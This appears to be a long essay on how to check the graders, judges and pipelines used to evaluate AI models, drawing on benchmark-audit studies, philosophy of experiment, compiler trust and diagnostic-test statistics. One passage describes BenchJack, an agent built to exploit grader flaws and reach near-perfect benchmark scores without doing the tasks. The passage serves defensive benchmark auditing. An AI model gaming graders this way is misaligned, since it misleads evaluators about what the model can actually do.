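Dev and colleagues conclude that Opus 4.5 tends to miss subtle violations and that Gemini tends to flag violations where there are none. Each conclusion is based on a difference of three transcripts. The 95% interval for five misses out of 16 is about 11% to 59%, so a larger test could easily rank the judges differently. All four models also date from 2025 or earlier. Combining the best three judges didn't help, since the group had the same error rates as GPT-4o alone.

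A person had to edit 14 of the 16 planted violations, mainly because the safety training of the model that wrote them interfered. Without those edits, the test could have penalised a judge for correctly passing a "violation" that broke no rule.

On FORTRESS, a benchmark on misuse, models rewrote answers to reverse the right verdict, and reviewers accepted the edits unchanged. The four judges agreed with the intended verdict on these rewrites only 50% of the time on average. Either the judges were poor or some rewrites hadn't reversed the right verdict. There were only ten source answers, so an evaluator could find out which by reading them.

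Dev and colleagues also report that changes in layout did more damage than changes in wording, but the layout changes may have done little harm on PERSUADE, a set of student essays that judges score from 1 to 6. Average agreement with the expected score was 60% after a paraphrase and 35%, 52.5% and 40% after three changes to the spacing, but it was only 37.5% for exact duplicates with no edits. Because the judges often missed the expected score even when nothing had changed, a test of an edit needs to include the unedited case for comparison.

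The simplest test makes no edit and gives the judge two identical answers, between which a sound judge should show no consistent preference. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) reports a study of 102 cases that passed every one of these clone tests but missed both of its strict standards for usefulness. (Dark current is the signal a light sensor gives in darkness.) The two results are compatible because a judge that chose at random would also show no consistent preference between identical answers.

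### Questions that behave oddly

A different approach needs no edits or known answers, only the results of many models on the same benchmark. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, begin with a table of ones and zeros showing which models got which questions right. They assume that a model's total score captures everything the benchmark measures about it, and that its answers are otherwise independent. Under those assumptions, the probability that model i answers question j correctly must have the form

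P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − zⱼ))

where θᵢ is the model's ability and zⱼ is the question's difficulty. A more able model then has a better chance on every question, so success on any one question should go with a higher total and with success on the others. A question that breaks this pattern deserves a closer look.

Here is a small invented example with six models:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Model 6 | Correlation with the rest |
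|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ten other questions | 9 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 | – |
| Question A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.95 |
| Question B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.95 |

Question B may have a wrong stored answer that only the weaker models give. Or the grader may mark correct answers wrong because of how strong models write them. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Truong and colleagues found a question with prices in dollars and cents where the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

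Experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) had real flaws. Precision was lower on the other eight.

The method also misses faults. An earlier human revision had marked 88 of 997 GSM8K questions as invalid, and none of the statistics that Truong and colleagues tried found all 88. Their expert, guided by the statistics, found 16 invalid questions that the revision had missed. The set therefore contains at least 104 invalid questions, so an expert who reviews only 50 questions will miss more than half of the invalid ones, even if all 50 are invalid.

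Some blind spots follow from the method itself. If a wrong stored answer makes every model fail a question, that question's column contains only zeros and can't correlate with anything. If the harness can't parse one model's format, that model scores badly on every question, so no single question looks odd. The totals also come from the pipeline being tested, so if most questions shared a fault, the sound ones would stand out. A sound question may also look suspicious because it tests a separate skill.

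The data requirements are heavy too. Truong and colleagues recommend using results from 60 to 80 models made by at least ten organisations, which the owner of a new or private benchmark is unlikely to have.

They also gave OpenAI's o1 model the questions, stored answers and sample responses, and asked it which questions were invalid. Stanford AI Lab's summary of the work reports 98% precision on the first 100 questions of GSM8K. That figure is puzzling because about 30 of those questions were invalid. If o1 had flagged all 30 and one valid question, its precision would have been 97%, and with no false alarms it would have been 100%. The 98% may be the share of all 100 questions that o1 classified correctly, or an average over several runs. Grading problems accounted for 28 of the 30 invalid questions, so the test hardly measures how well a model finds wrong stored answers.

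### Models that audit benchmarks

Some tools now use language models to search a whole benchmark for faults. Tu and colleagues built BenchGuard, which gives a model a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and environment settings and prompts it to find contradictions between them. The tool needs no results from other models and could have caught the mismatched file names.

To measure what it misses, Tu and colleagues used 50 tasks from BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark. Human experts had independently revised 17 of them, correcting 24 separate issues:

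| Auditor | Issues matched exactly, of 24 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best single model | 13 |
| Five models together | 20 |
| Five models together, counting partial matches | 23 |

All five models missed one issue, an ambiguous definition of "frequency ratio". A language model decided which findings matched. Tu and colleagues checked every exact match by hand and found no errors, but when two other models did the matching, they counted 19 and 17 exact matches instead of 20.

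A more serious limitation is that none of the 24 issues was a fault in a grading script. Twenty-one were incomplete instructions and three were errors in the reference solution. The 83% therefore mainly measures how well the tool finds incomplete instructions, and does not show how many grader bugs it would miss.

Precision is hard to state for a different reason, which is that a finding outside the experts' list of known issues isn't necessarily false. Tu and colleagues report that on the 17 revised tasks, between 56% and 83% of each model's findings matched a known issue at least partly. Across all 50 tasks, the five models produced 383 findings, counting repeats, of which 111 matched a known issue and 272 didn't. Tu and colleagues reviewed all 272 and judged 24 to be strong evidence of real contradictions, found in five tasks. In one, the grading code removed minus signs. In another, the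 reference solution silently dropped two samples, an error that all five models had noticed and the experts had not corrected.

By that count, about 35% of the findings pointed to something that experts had fixed or that looked like a real contradiction. Most of the others were complaints about things that didn't affect the score or disputes about defensible scientific choices. Low precision is tolerable when the audit costs under $15 and sorting the findings takes less than an hour.

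Other tools search for graders that an agent could exploit. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, a coding agent that tries to score as highly as possible without doing any of the tasks. It must use the benchmark's official entry point and only the information and actions available to a model under test. It found 219 flaws across ten popular agent benchmarks and obtained near-perfect scores on nine of them.

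This kind of search largely avoids the oracle problem, because an attempt that did none of the work should score zero, so a high score proves that the grader gives false passes. It shows that an agent could pass without doing the work, but not that any agent on the leaderboard has done so. The search also can't find correct work that the grader rejects.

Wang, Li and colleagues then alternated attacks with repairs on four of the benchmarks. The share of tasks that BenchJack could exploit fell from nearly 100% to under 10%, and on two benchmarks it reached zero within three rounds. Zero means only that BenchJack found no exploits, and a more capable agent, or one that tried different attacks, might still find some.

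### What a clean result licenses

Suppose a grader passes all 50 correct controls and fails all 50 wrong ones. If it made errors on more than about 6% of correct answers like these, it would have less than a 5% chance of grading all 50 correctly, and the same holds for the wrong answers. Its sensitivity and specificity are therefore probably at least 0.94. Using these bounds in the equation for the true success rate, a reported pass rate of 40% corresponds to a true rate between 36% and 43%. Without these bounds, the true rate could be anything from zero to 100%.

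That is a large gain for an afternoon's work, but it applies only to answers that resemble the controls. If all 50 correct controls had been bare numbers with two decimal places, the second team's text comparison would have marked them all correct, and the team would have trusted its measured rate of 40% when the true rate was 80%. Adding a thousand more bare numbers would have made the team more confident without exposing the fault, which a single control with a unit would have revealed.

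Reading items by hand has similar limits. If a share p of items is faulty, the number someone must read to have a probability C of meeting at least one faulty item is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

Ballı uses this formula to justify reading 15 to 20 items. For a 99% chance, it gives:

| Share of items that are faulty | Items to read |
|---|---|
| 30% | 13 |
| 20% | 21 |
| 10% | 44 |
| 1% | 459 |

If a reader checks 20 items and finds nothing wrong, it is very unlikely that a fifth of the set is broken. But if 5% were broken, the reader would still have a 36% chance of finding nothing wrong in 20. The formula also assumes that the reader recognises a faulty item on sight, which is reasonable for a two-word fragment but not for a subtly wrong answer in biochemistry.

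A clean test result therefore supports the claim that the faults the evaluator looked for are absent, or at least rare, in the kinds of cases tested. Extending that claim to other cases assumes that the grader treats them the same way. A grader that handles 96.12 will probably handle 97.12, but it may not handle 1,096.12 if its extraction pattern stops at a comma. Reading the pattern would settle that doubt without another test. If an evaluator writes only "we validated the grader", readers can't judge such assumptions. A list of the planted faults and the answer formats tested would let them see that nobody had tested a number with a comma.

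## If every check can be faulty, where does checking end?

A list of tests shows readers which faults an evaluator looked for, but the code that ran those tests can be faulty too. In July 2026, Li and colleagues described the faults they had found in their own pipeline, which they had built to audit other people's benchmarks. It edited benchmark items and measured how far a model's score moved. An edit to an item's layout or wording should barely affect the score, while an edit to its meaning usually should. They summarised each result as a ratio:

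ratio = M / max(L, W, 0.01)

M, L and W are the average absolute changes in score after edits to meaning, layout and wording, respectively. A ratio well above 1 suggests that the model responds more to an item's meaning than to its layout or wording. The 0.01 prevents division by zero.

They tested two small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on 200 items from each of five safety benchmarks. This gave ten pairings of a model with a benchmark, which they call cells.

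### Five kinds of fault in one audit

Li and colleagues sort the faults into five classes:

| Class | Example from the audit | What the number seemed to show |
|---|---|---|
| The edit never reaches the scorer | A change to the answer labels left every TruthfulQA and BBQ prompt as it was | The model ignores layout |
| The pattern can't read the answer | 56% of Qwen's TruthfulQA answers counted as incorrect by default | Layout affects what the model knows |
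| The scoring departs from the benchmark's method | Mistral scored 0.99 on CrowS-Pairs for choosing stereotypes | Near-perfect fairness |
| The error bars separate paired results | An interval 26.4 wide around a ratio of about 9.5 | The result is very unstable |
| The ratio doesn't suit the benchmark | Qwen's score on BBQ didn't move when the people in the question changed | Either a fair model or a broken benchmark |

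The label edit shows how a repair can leave an error in place. The edit stored the new label style in a field that the prompt-building code didn't read. The team corrected that code and checked its prompts, and only 0.2% of the TruthfulQA prompts were unchanged. But the scorer built its own prompts in another file, and 100% of those were still unchanged.

The evidence for the error-bar fault is weaker. The code estimated uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples of items, but it sampled the original and edited versions separately instead of keeping each pair together. The wide interval comes from a third model that the team later dropped, so there is no before-and-after comparison for the same cell.

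One fault arose during the repairs, in the new scorer for ToxiGen, a benchmark in which the model classifies texts as toxic or non-toxic. The scorer compared the probabilities of the tokens for "toxic" and "non-toxic", but it requested only the model's 50 most likely next tokens, and on most items neither answer was among them. It then gave both answers a probability of zero and broke the tie by choosing the more common class.

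As a result, layout and wording edits didn't change the score at all, which looked like perfect stability. Edits to meaning changed it by 0.2, because the answer key changed while the default answer didn't. The formula turns these changes into a ratio of 0.2 / 0.01 = 20, which would have looked excellent. The team found the fault by inspecting the stored probabilities for each cell, and fixed it by requesting the two tokens by name.

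One number in the final results deserves the same suspicion. On TruthfulQA, edits to meaning changed both models' scores by 1.000, the largest change possible. Qwen had originally answered 97 of the 200 questions correctly, so an average change of 1.000 requires all 97 right answers to become wrong and all 103 wrong answers to become right after every edit. A model that understood the edits would be unlikely to do this, but it would happen if the answer key reversed and the model kept giving the same answers. Li and colleagues had replaced an earlier edit that only inverted the key, and they warn that a large change could come from an undetected scoring fault. They did not release the models' individual predictions with the paper, which could settle the matter.

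### A gate for the audit

To stop faulty results from being reported as findings, Li and colleagues propose six checks:

| Check | Condition | Status |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Fewer than 20% of edits leave the scorer's prompt unchanged, and any extraction pattern reads at least 95% of answers | Partly in place |
| G2 | The unedited score beats guessing by at least two standard errors | In place |
| G3 | Layout or wording edits change the score by at least 0.02 | In place |
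| G4 | The error bars keep each item's versions together | In place |
| G5 | The report states whether edits to meaning should change the answers on this benchmark | Proposed |
| G6 | After each scoring repair, someone inspects the output for every cell and adds a test that the old code fails | Proposed |

Three cells were ineligible because an edit didn't reach the scorer or the ratio didn't suit the benchmark. Three relied on scorers that nobody had validated, and two failed a numerical check. The remaining two, both on TruthfulQA, were "exploratory". No cell could have been "confirmatory", because G5 and G6 were only proposals. As Li and colleagues point out, the lack of confirmatory cells therefore isn't evidence against the benchmarks.

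The gate would still have prevented some serious mistakes. The highest ratio in the study, about 85, came from Mistral on XSTest, a test of whether models refuse harmless requests. Layout edits had changed that score by only 0.012, and dividing by such a small number inflated the ratio. G3 caught this, and it would also have caught the ToxiGen fault, where the corresponding change was zero. But both TruthfulQA cells passed every numerical check despite their suspicious 1.000, because no check tests whether a change is too large.

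The gate can be faulty too. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) reports a project that ended two campaigns because the language models it was auditing had missed preset thresholds. No instrument of that kind could have reached either threshold, so the failures revealed nothing about those particular models. A three-yuan pilot exposed one of these errors after 52,988 audited attempts. The paper proposes simulating a gate before adopting it, in effect to measure its sensitivity and specificity, and using it only if it passes at least 90% of healthy instruments and no more than 10% of degraded ones.

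### Keeping the errors on record

Li and colleagues also want every audit to publish a chronology of its errors, because the final numbers don't show how many faults the team fixed along the way. Seven of their ten cells changed verdict after the repairs. For each fault, the chronology would give:

- an identifier and the class of fault
- when and how someone found it
- which cells it affected
- what a reader would have seen in the reported numbers
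- whether the team inherited it or introduced it during a repair
- the fix, with a test that the old code fails
- the main result before and after the fix
- whether the fault remains, and why

They consider an entry auditable only if it includes both the misleading number and the before-and-after results. Their own published chronology condenses both and leaves the details to a later release, so most of its entries don't yet meet that standard.

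They count the ToxiGen fault as the only one introduced by a repair, although the scorer that ignored the new labels also belonged to the repaired pipeline. Either way, each repair creates new code that somebody needs to check.

An evaluator can also look for places where the code might hide an error. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) lists 76 places where an error could surface or disappear, 36 of them in the team's own pipeline. In 24 of the 76, the error would leave no trace. Four of the faults found in this search could have corrupted the meaning of a run. The team fixed one and argued that the other three had done no harm.

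This search doesn't depend on any score looking odd, and it ends when the reader reaches the last file. But it wouldn't have found the CrowS-Pairs fault, because that code ran without any error.

### The experimenters' regress

Scientists face a similar problem when they build an instrument to look for something nobody has detected. In *Changing Order*, Collins (1985) called this the experimenters' regress. His main example was the search for gravitational waves, the tiny distortions of space that general relativity predicts.

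In the late 1960s, Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland hung a large aluminium bar and attached crystals that turned its vibrations into an electrical signal. To rule out local disturbances, he looked for pulses that reached two bars far apart at the same moment. According to Feiten's summary of Collins's chapter, in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Weber claimed about seven detections a day in 1969. Six other experiments found none.

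Those six results count against Weber only if the detectors worked. A good detector gives the correct result, but the correct result depended on whether detectable waves were reaching Earth, and physicists needed a good detector to find that out. Repeating the experiment didn't obviously solve this problem, because people could question each new detector too. Weber criticised all six experiments, and even his critics found fault with five of them.

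The problem doesn't arise for every instrument. Franklin and Collins discuss a scientist who struggled to copy a type of laser he knew well. Nobody doubted that such a laser could work or wondered whether a given one was working, because a working laser could vaporise concrete. Collins agreed that this broke the circle.

The grader for the delivery task is like the laser, because anyone can calculate a mean and see whether the grader accepts it. A test for an ability that no system has ever shown is more like Weber's bar. If every model fails, the models may lack the ability or the test may be unable to detect it, and there is no successful attempt to check the test against.

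### Franklin's reply and Collins's answer

Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher of science, argues that physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's claim. His *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* (2010) describes how the critics calibrated their detectors by injecting pulses of known energy, which they could detect but Weber's method of analysis could not. The critics also exchanged data and programs, and found nothing in their own data even when they used Weber's method.

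Weber's work had specific faults as well. He admitted that a programming error had produced false coincidences between his two detectors. He also reported coincidences between two detectors in data recorded four hours apart, though a real wave would have reached both at almost the same time.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), which Franklin co-wrote, lists further ways to defend a result. One is to use a different kind of instrument. Biologists saw the same dense bodies in cells through several types of microscope, and it would be a strange coincidence if such different instruments all produced the same false pattern. Another is to rule out the plausible sources of error one by one. According to the entry, no single method or fixed combination of methods guarantees a correct result.

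Collins argues that calibration also relies on an assumption, because an injected pulse tests a detector only if it affects the bar much as a gravitational wave would. As Feiten explains, one researcher objected that an electrical pulse acts on one end of the bar, whereas a wave acts on all of it. Collins thinks Weber could have defended his claim for longer by rejecting this form of calibration. In his view, the pulses helped to settle the dispute because physicists accepted limits on how they could interpret the results, limits that the test couldn't impose by itself.

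This does show that calibration can't force agreement, but each new explanation of a result can create another prediction to test. Weber suggested that his bar might be in an unusually sensitive state, in which a small push released stored energy. According to Franklin, Ronald Drever's group injected pulses too weak for its detector to register and waited two months, but none became detectable. Weber also proposed that real waves lasted longer than his critics expected, but Drever looked for longer pulses and found none.

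Social factors also played a part in the dispute. Weber's critics had accused him of adjusting his detection threshold to get a result, and in 1976 he published evidence that his signal didn't depend on where he set it. Franklin found that nobody tried to answer this evidence, which he takes as a sign that Weber had lost all credibility in the field. Collins (1981), in *Son of Seven Sexes*, credits the end of the dispute largely to the physicist Richard Garwin, whose blunt published rejection encouraged others to be equally firm.

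Even so, a social explanation doesn't rule out a scientific one. Collins found that physicists judged the experiments partly by reputation, personality and the size of the laboratory, and concluded that no set of scientific criteria could settle the matter. Feiten objects that people may use unscientific criteria even when scientific ones exist. *Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves* (2022) takes a middle view: the experiments alone may not have settled the matter, but physicists had good reasons to trust some experts more than others.

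Collins and Franklin now disagree less than they once did. Collins says he never claimed that Weber's critics were irrational or that replication was impossible. In their joint chapter, he and Franklin describe their remaining disagreement as an ordinary one between historians about methods and motives.

Evaluators should agree on the calibration before seeing the results. A team that has accepted 20 planted cheats as a fair test of its reviewers can't easily dismiss the result if the reviewers miss half. The unreachable thresholds show the risk of committing to a test that nobody has tried.

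### Duhem's problem

Even when everyone accepts a result, it may not show which belief was wrong. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* explains that a hypothesis h predicts a result e only together with background assumptions b. If e doesn't occur, then h or b is false, but the result doesn't show which.

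In the delivery task, h is that the agent can compute the mean for March. The background assumptions are that the prompt arrived intact, the records were readable, the stored answer was right and the grader worked. A reported failure shows that at least one of these five statements is false.

Logic alone can't choose between them, but knowing how reliable each assumption is can help. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the agent can do the task. Suppose also that the assumptions hold independently of one another, and that any false statement produces a failure:

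| Chance that each assumption holds | Chance that the agent was unable, given a failure | Chance that some assumption was false, given a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 37% | 69% |
| 99% | 74% | 29% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 4% |

The last two columns can add up to more than 100% because the agent and the pipeline can both fail at once. In the top row, each assumption is more reliable than the agent, but the pipeline is more likely to have failed because it depends on four assumptions. Testing the assumptions separately moves an evaluator to a lower row, where the same reported failure is much better evidence about the agent.

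Qwen's result on BBQ is harder to interpret. BBQ tests for social bias, and a fair model should give the same answer when only the people's demographic group changes. Qwen's score didn't change at all, but it was 0.34 on three-option questions, where guessing gives 0.33. The model may have been fair, or it may not have understood the questions well enough for its biases to show.

### An instrument that certifies itself

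One tempting shortcut is to use an instrument to check its own results. In "Reliabilism Leveled" (2000), the philosopher Jonathan Vogel imagines a driver named Roxanne who trusts her petrol gauge without ever having checked it. When it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the reading was correct. After many such readings, she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

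Roxanne hasn't learned anything about the gauge, because a broken one would have given her the same perfect record. Vogel aimed the example at reliabilism, the theory that a belief can count as knowledge if it comes from a reliable process. If the gauge happens to be reliable, reliabilism seems to imply that Roxanne knows each fact in her argument, and therefore knows its conclusion, which she reached far too easily. Philosophers call reasoning like hers bootstrapping.

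Stewart Cohen showed in a 2002 paper on "easy knowledge" that the problem is more general. If people can learn from a source before they know it is reliable, they seem able to use what they learn from it to conclude that it is reliable. If they must know that it is reliable first, they need a second source to establish this, then a third to establish that the second is reliable, and so on.

An evaluation is circular if it counts a grader's verdicts as correct because the same grader produced them. Nobody would do this openly, but it can happen indirectly. For example, a team might ask a model to write the answer key and then validate the same model as a judge against that key. If the model consistently treats a false answer as true, the error appears in both the key and the verdicts, so the two agree.

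One reply to Cohen is that checking is worthwhile only if it could have gone badly. Let G be the claim that the gauge is good. By Bayes' rule, a check changes the odds on G by the factor

P(result if G is true) / P(result if G is false)

Roxanne's method reports agreement whether or not the gauge is good, so the probability of agreement is 1 in both cases and the odds that the gauge is good stay the same. If she adds 20 litres and watches the needle, a good gauge will almost certainly move by the right amount and a stuck one won't, so a correct reading is evidence that the gauge works. She can run this test without first proving that the gauge is reliable. She does have to trust the petrol pump, but she can check it separately, for example by filling a container of known size.

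Under this reply, an instrument can sometimes be used to test itself. A judge can fail the test in which it compares two identical answers, so passing is some evidence, though weak.

Boyd similarly argues in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics* that calibration needn't be circular if it uses a signal other than the one the experiment is designed to detect. Calibration still relies on earlier procedures, but scientists can adopt some assumptions tentatively and revise them if later results conflict.

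### A clean program with a hidden fault

In his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust", Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a software fault that reading the code can't reveal. The fault depends on a compiler, the program that turns human-readable source code into a program the computer can run. Programmers often use one version of a compiler to build the next.

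Thompson described changing a compiler in two ways. Whenever it compiled the program that checks users' passwords, it would add a secret password. Whenever it compiled its own source code, it would add both changes to the new compiler. He could then delete the changes from the source. Anyone who read that source would find nothing wrong, but compiling it with the altered compiler would produce another compiler with both changes.

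Source code therefore isn't conclusive evidence of what a program does. Someone who reads a grader's code is likewise trusting the software that runs it. The audit by Li and colleagues had a far more ordinary version of this gap, in which the code the team checked did not build the scorer's prompts.

Checking the compiler with another compiler seems to invite the same doubt again. David A. Wheeler, a computer scientist, worked out a test that largely avoids this, called diverse double-compiling, in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation. Let A be the suspect compiler and S its published source code. The tester first confirms that A produces an exact copy of itself when it compiles S. The tester then brings in T, a compiler from a different source:

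1. Use T to compile S. Call the result B.
2. Use B to compile S again. Call the result C.
3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

B will probably differ from A, because T generates different machine code. But if A is honest, A and B are both translations of S, so they should behave the same way and produce the same output when they compile S. A produces A when it compiles S, so C, which B produces from S, should match A exactly. If A contains Thompson's trick and T doesn't, C will lack the trick and won't match A.

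T doesn't have to be a better compiler than A. It can be slow, and it can have bugs and even secret tricks of its own, as long as they don't affect how it compiles S. The tester only has to trust T to compile S correctly. To defeat the test, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways.

A match shows that A corresponds to S, but not that S is good code. If someone wrote the secret password into the source, A and C would both contain it and still match. The test also requires compilation to be repeatable, because even a harmless detail like a date stored in the file could cause a mismatch.

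An evaluator can use the same method to check a grader that follows fixed rules. A second programmer writes another grader from the same specification, without seeing the first, and both graders score the same stored answers. Any disagreement points to a fault in at least one grader or an ambiguity in the specification. Agreement is reassuring only if the programmers didn't make the same mistake, and it can't show that the specification is sensible.

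### Does checking have to go on forever?

The regress would be vicious if every check needed another that was just as doubtful. In practice, a check can be much simpler than the thing it tests, and the benefit of checking the check soon shrinks. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a pipeline contains a fault. A working check would catch the fault 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm, while a broken check reports that all is well whatever happens. The check then finds nothing:

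| Chance that the check works | Chance that the pipeline still has a fault |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12.1% |
| 90% | 4.5% |
| 99% | 2.7% |
| 100% | 2.4% |

Testing a check that might well be broken is worth the effort. But once the evaluator is 99% sure the check works, more testing of it can't bring the remaining doubt below 2.4%, because even a working check misses some faults. At that point, a different kind of check is more useful than another layer of checks on the first.

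People often stop checking merely because the answer looks right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Einstein and the physicist Wander de Haas were measuring a magnetic property of the electron and stopped looking for errors when they got a value of 1, which agreed with their theory. Later measurements settled on a value that disagreed with the theory.

It is sometimes reasonable to adjust an instrument until it gives the expected answer. When the physicist Giacomo Morpurgo looked for particles with a fraction of the electron's charge, his apparatus first gave a continuous spread of charges. He moved two metal plates further apart and then found only whole-number charges. According to the encyclopedia, the adjustment was justified because decades of experiments had shown that ordinary charges come in whole units, and any working apparatus had to reproduce that. Einstein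 and de Haas, by contrast, stopped checking because their result agreed with the theory they were testing.

An evaluator can therefore reasonably stop at a check whose answer is known independently of the claim under test, and which is simple enough that a fault in it would be hard to miss. For the delivery task, the evaluator could work out the mean of three delivery times by hand, or open the file to see whether the script is there. These steps still rely on arithmetic and on the computer displaying the file correctly, but people test both constantly in other work, and a fault in either would cause trouble far beyond the evaluation.

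A check like that can't settle every dispute. Someone could read Qwen's answers on BBQ and find that it chose the same option every time, which would explain a score close to guessing. If the answers varied, they could test whether the model understood the questions. But comparing files or recalculating the score can't settle a disagreement about what counts as fair treatment.

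## Can a general procedure separate measurement errors from real failures?

An evaluator can check one grader against answers worked out by hand. A general procedure would take any pipeline and its results and identify which failures came from the system under test and which from the pipeline. Computability theory rules out a program that could correctly determine, for every possible grader, whether it works. There is also a statistical problem, even with a single simple grader, that unlimited computing time would not solve, because different mixtures of real failures and grading errors can produce exactly the same verdicts.

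### Why no tool can check every grader

Some facts about a program concern its text, such as whether it contains an "if" statement, and others concern its behaviour, such as whether it returns the right verdict for every answer. In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide a behavioural property for all programs, unless every program has the property or none does.

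The proof builds on an earlier result by Alan Turing, that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose someone had a tool that could tell whether any grader was correct. Take a correct grader G and any program Q, and write a new grader that does two things:

1. It runs Q to the end and ignores the output.
2. It grades the answer exactly as G would.

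If Q stops, the new grader is slow but correct. If Q runs forever, the new grader never returns a verdict, so it is faulty. Checking the new grader with the tool would therefore reveal whether Q stops, for any Q, and Turing showed that no general procedure can do that.

Testing has a similar limit. Howden (1976), in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy*, called a set of tests reliable for a program if it exposes an error whenever the program contains one. Every program has a reliable set, because one input that triggers the fault is enough for a faulty program and any set will do for a correct one. But Howden proved that no effective procedure can produce a reliable set for every program.

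A different odd grader shows why. Given an answer n characters long, it runs Q for n steps, then returns the right verdict if Q is still running and the wrong one if Q has stopped. This grader always finishes, and it is faulty exactly when Q eventually stops. If a procedure could always supply a reliable set of tests, an evaluator could run the grader on them, compare its verdicts with G's, and learn whether Q ever stops.

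These results only rule out any method that works for all programs. They don't prevent anyone from proving that a particular grader is correct, and nobody writes graders like these two. A tool can also avoid the limit by sometimes answering "don't know", or by rejecting some good graders along with all the faulty ones.

Prior knowledge about the program helps too. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976) proves that a finite set of tests is enough if the program under test and the correct program both belong to a known finite list. The expected number of tests is at most the logarithm of the length of the list. With logarithms to base 2, the bound is about ten tests for a thousand candidates and twenty for a million. However, the list has to include the program under test with whatever fault it contains. Mutation testing relies on a looser version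 of this assumption, that the program is either right or close to right.

An evaluator with 500 stored answers doesn't need a grader that works on every possible answer. Any computer can run the grader on those 500 in moments. But if nobody knows which of the 500 are right, the grader's verdicts are the only evidence of which ones are.

### Counting unknowns

One grader can't separate measurement errors from real failures, because its pass rate is a single number that depends on three unknowns: the system's true success rate, the grader's sensitivity, and the grader's specificity.

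With a second grader, each attempt gets two verdicts. There are four possible pairs of verdicts, and their shares add up to 100%, so the evaluator learns three independent numbers. But the second grader's own sensitivity and specificity are also unknown, which brings the total number of unknowns to five.

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, found a way to close the gap. They were studying medical tests for which no perfect test existed to compare against, and they proposed applying two imperfect tests to two populations in which the disease was not equally common. For an evaluation, the populations could be the attempts of two different agents. The second agent adds three observed numbers but only one unknown, its own success rate:

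| Graders | Agents | Independent numbers observed | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

The count depends on the assumptions that each grader has the same sensitivity and specificity for both agents, and that the graders err independently given the truth. Independence here means that, for someone who already knows whether an attempt succeeded, the first grader's verdict does not help predict the second's. Without these assumptions, the table would need extra rows of unknowns.

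Having as many numbers as unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique solution. Leo Goodman showed this in 1974, but many people believe otherwise, as Jones, Johnson and colleagues (2010) say in *Identifiability of Models for Multiple Diagnostic Testing*. For example, if two agents have the same success rate, the second produces the same shares as the first, and the evaluator again has only three useful numbers.

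### Two graders, two agents

In this invented example, agents A and B each make 1,000 attempts, and two graders judge them all:

| Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 508 | 203 |
| Pass | Fail | 252 | 207 |
| Fail | Pass | 72 | 77 |
| Fail | Fail | 168 | 513 |

Grader 1 passes 76% of A's attempts and 41% of B's. Grader 2 passes 58% and 28%.

For each agent, let q₁ and q₂ be the two pass rates, and let c be the share of attempts that both graders pass, minus q₁q₂. This c measures how much more often the graders pass the same attempt than they would by coincidence. Write J for a grader's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1. Under the two assumptions,

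q₁ = (1 − t₁) + J₁p

q₂ = (1 − t₂) + J₂p

c = J₁J₂p(1 − p)

Subtracting B's pass rates from A's removes t₁ and t₂. It leaves 0.35 = J₁(p_A − p_B) for grader 1 and 0.30 = J₂(p_A − p_B) for grader 2. The product of these differences is 0.105. The values of c are 0.0672 for A and 0.0882 for B, and dividing each by 0.105 cancels J₁ and J₂:

p_A(1 − p_A) / (p_A − p_B)² = 0.64

p_B(1 − p_B) / (p_A − p_B)² = 0.84

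These two equations hold if A succeeds 80% of the time and B 30%. Putting those values back gives grader 1 a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and grader 2 a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9. The evaluator has recovered all six unknowns without knowing the right verdict for any attempt.

There is a second solution, in which A succeeds 20% of the time and B 70%, and both graders pass wrong answers more often than right ones. To exclude it, the evaluator has to assume that a grader passes right answers at least slightly more often than wrong ones. This assumption is weak enough that one small model in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) meets it despite accepting 78.6% of wrong items, because it accepted about 88% of right ones.

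Even the correct solution gives only a probability that an individual attempt succeeded. About 24 of A's 168 attempts that both graders failed should be real successes, but we can't tell which ones from the counts. The probability also depends on the agent, even when the verdicts are the same. If grader 1 passes an attempt and grader 2 fails it, the chance that it really succeeded is 86% for A and 39% for B.

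Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using data from 555 people in a school district and 1,322 at a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. An earlier study of 362 patients with culture-confirmed tuberculosis found similar miss rates, 3.0% and 3.3%. That comparison supports the estimated miss rates but not the false positive rates, since every patient in it had the disease. Hui and Walter thought it reasonable to assume independence for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but the assumption is less plausible for two skin tests on the arm.

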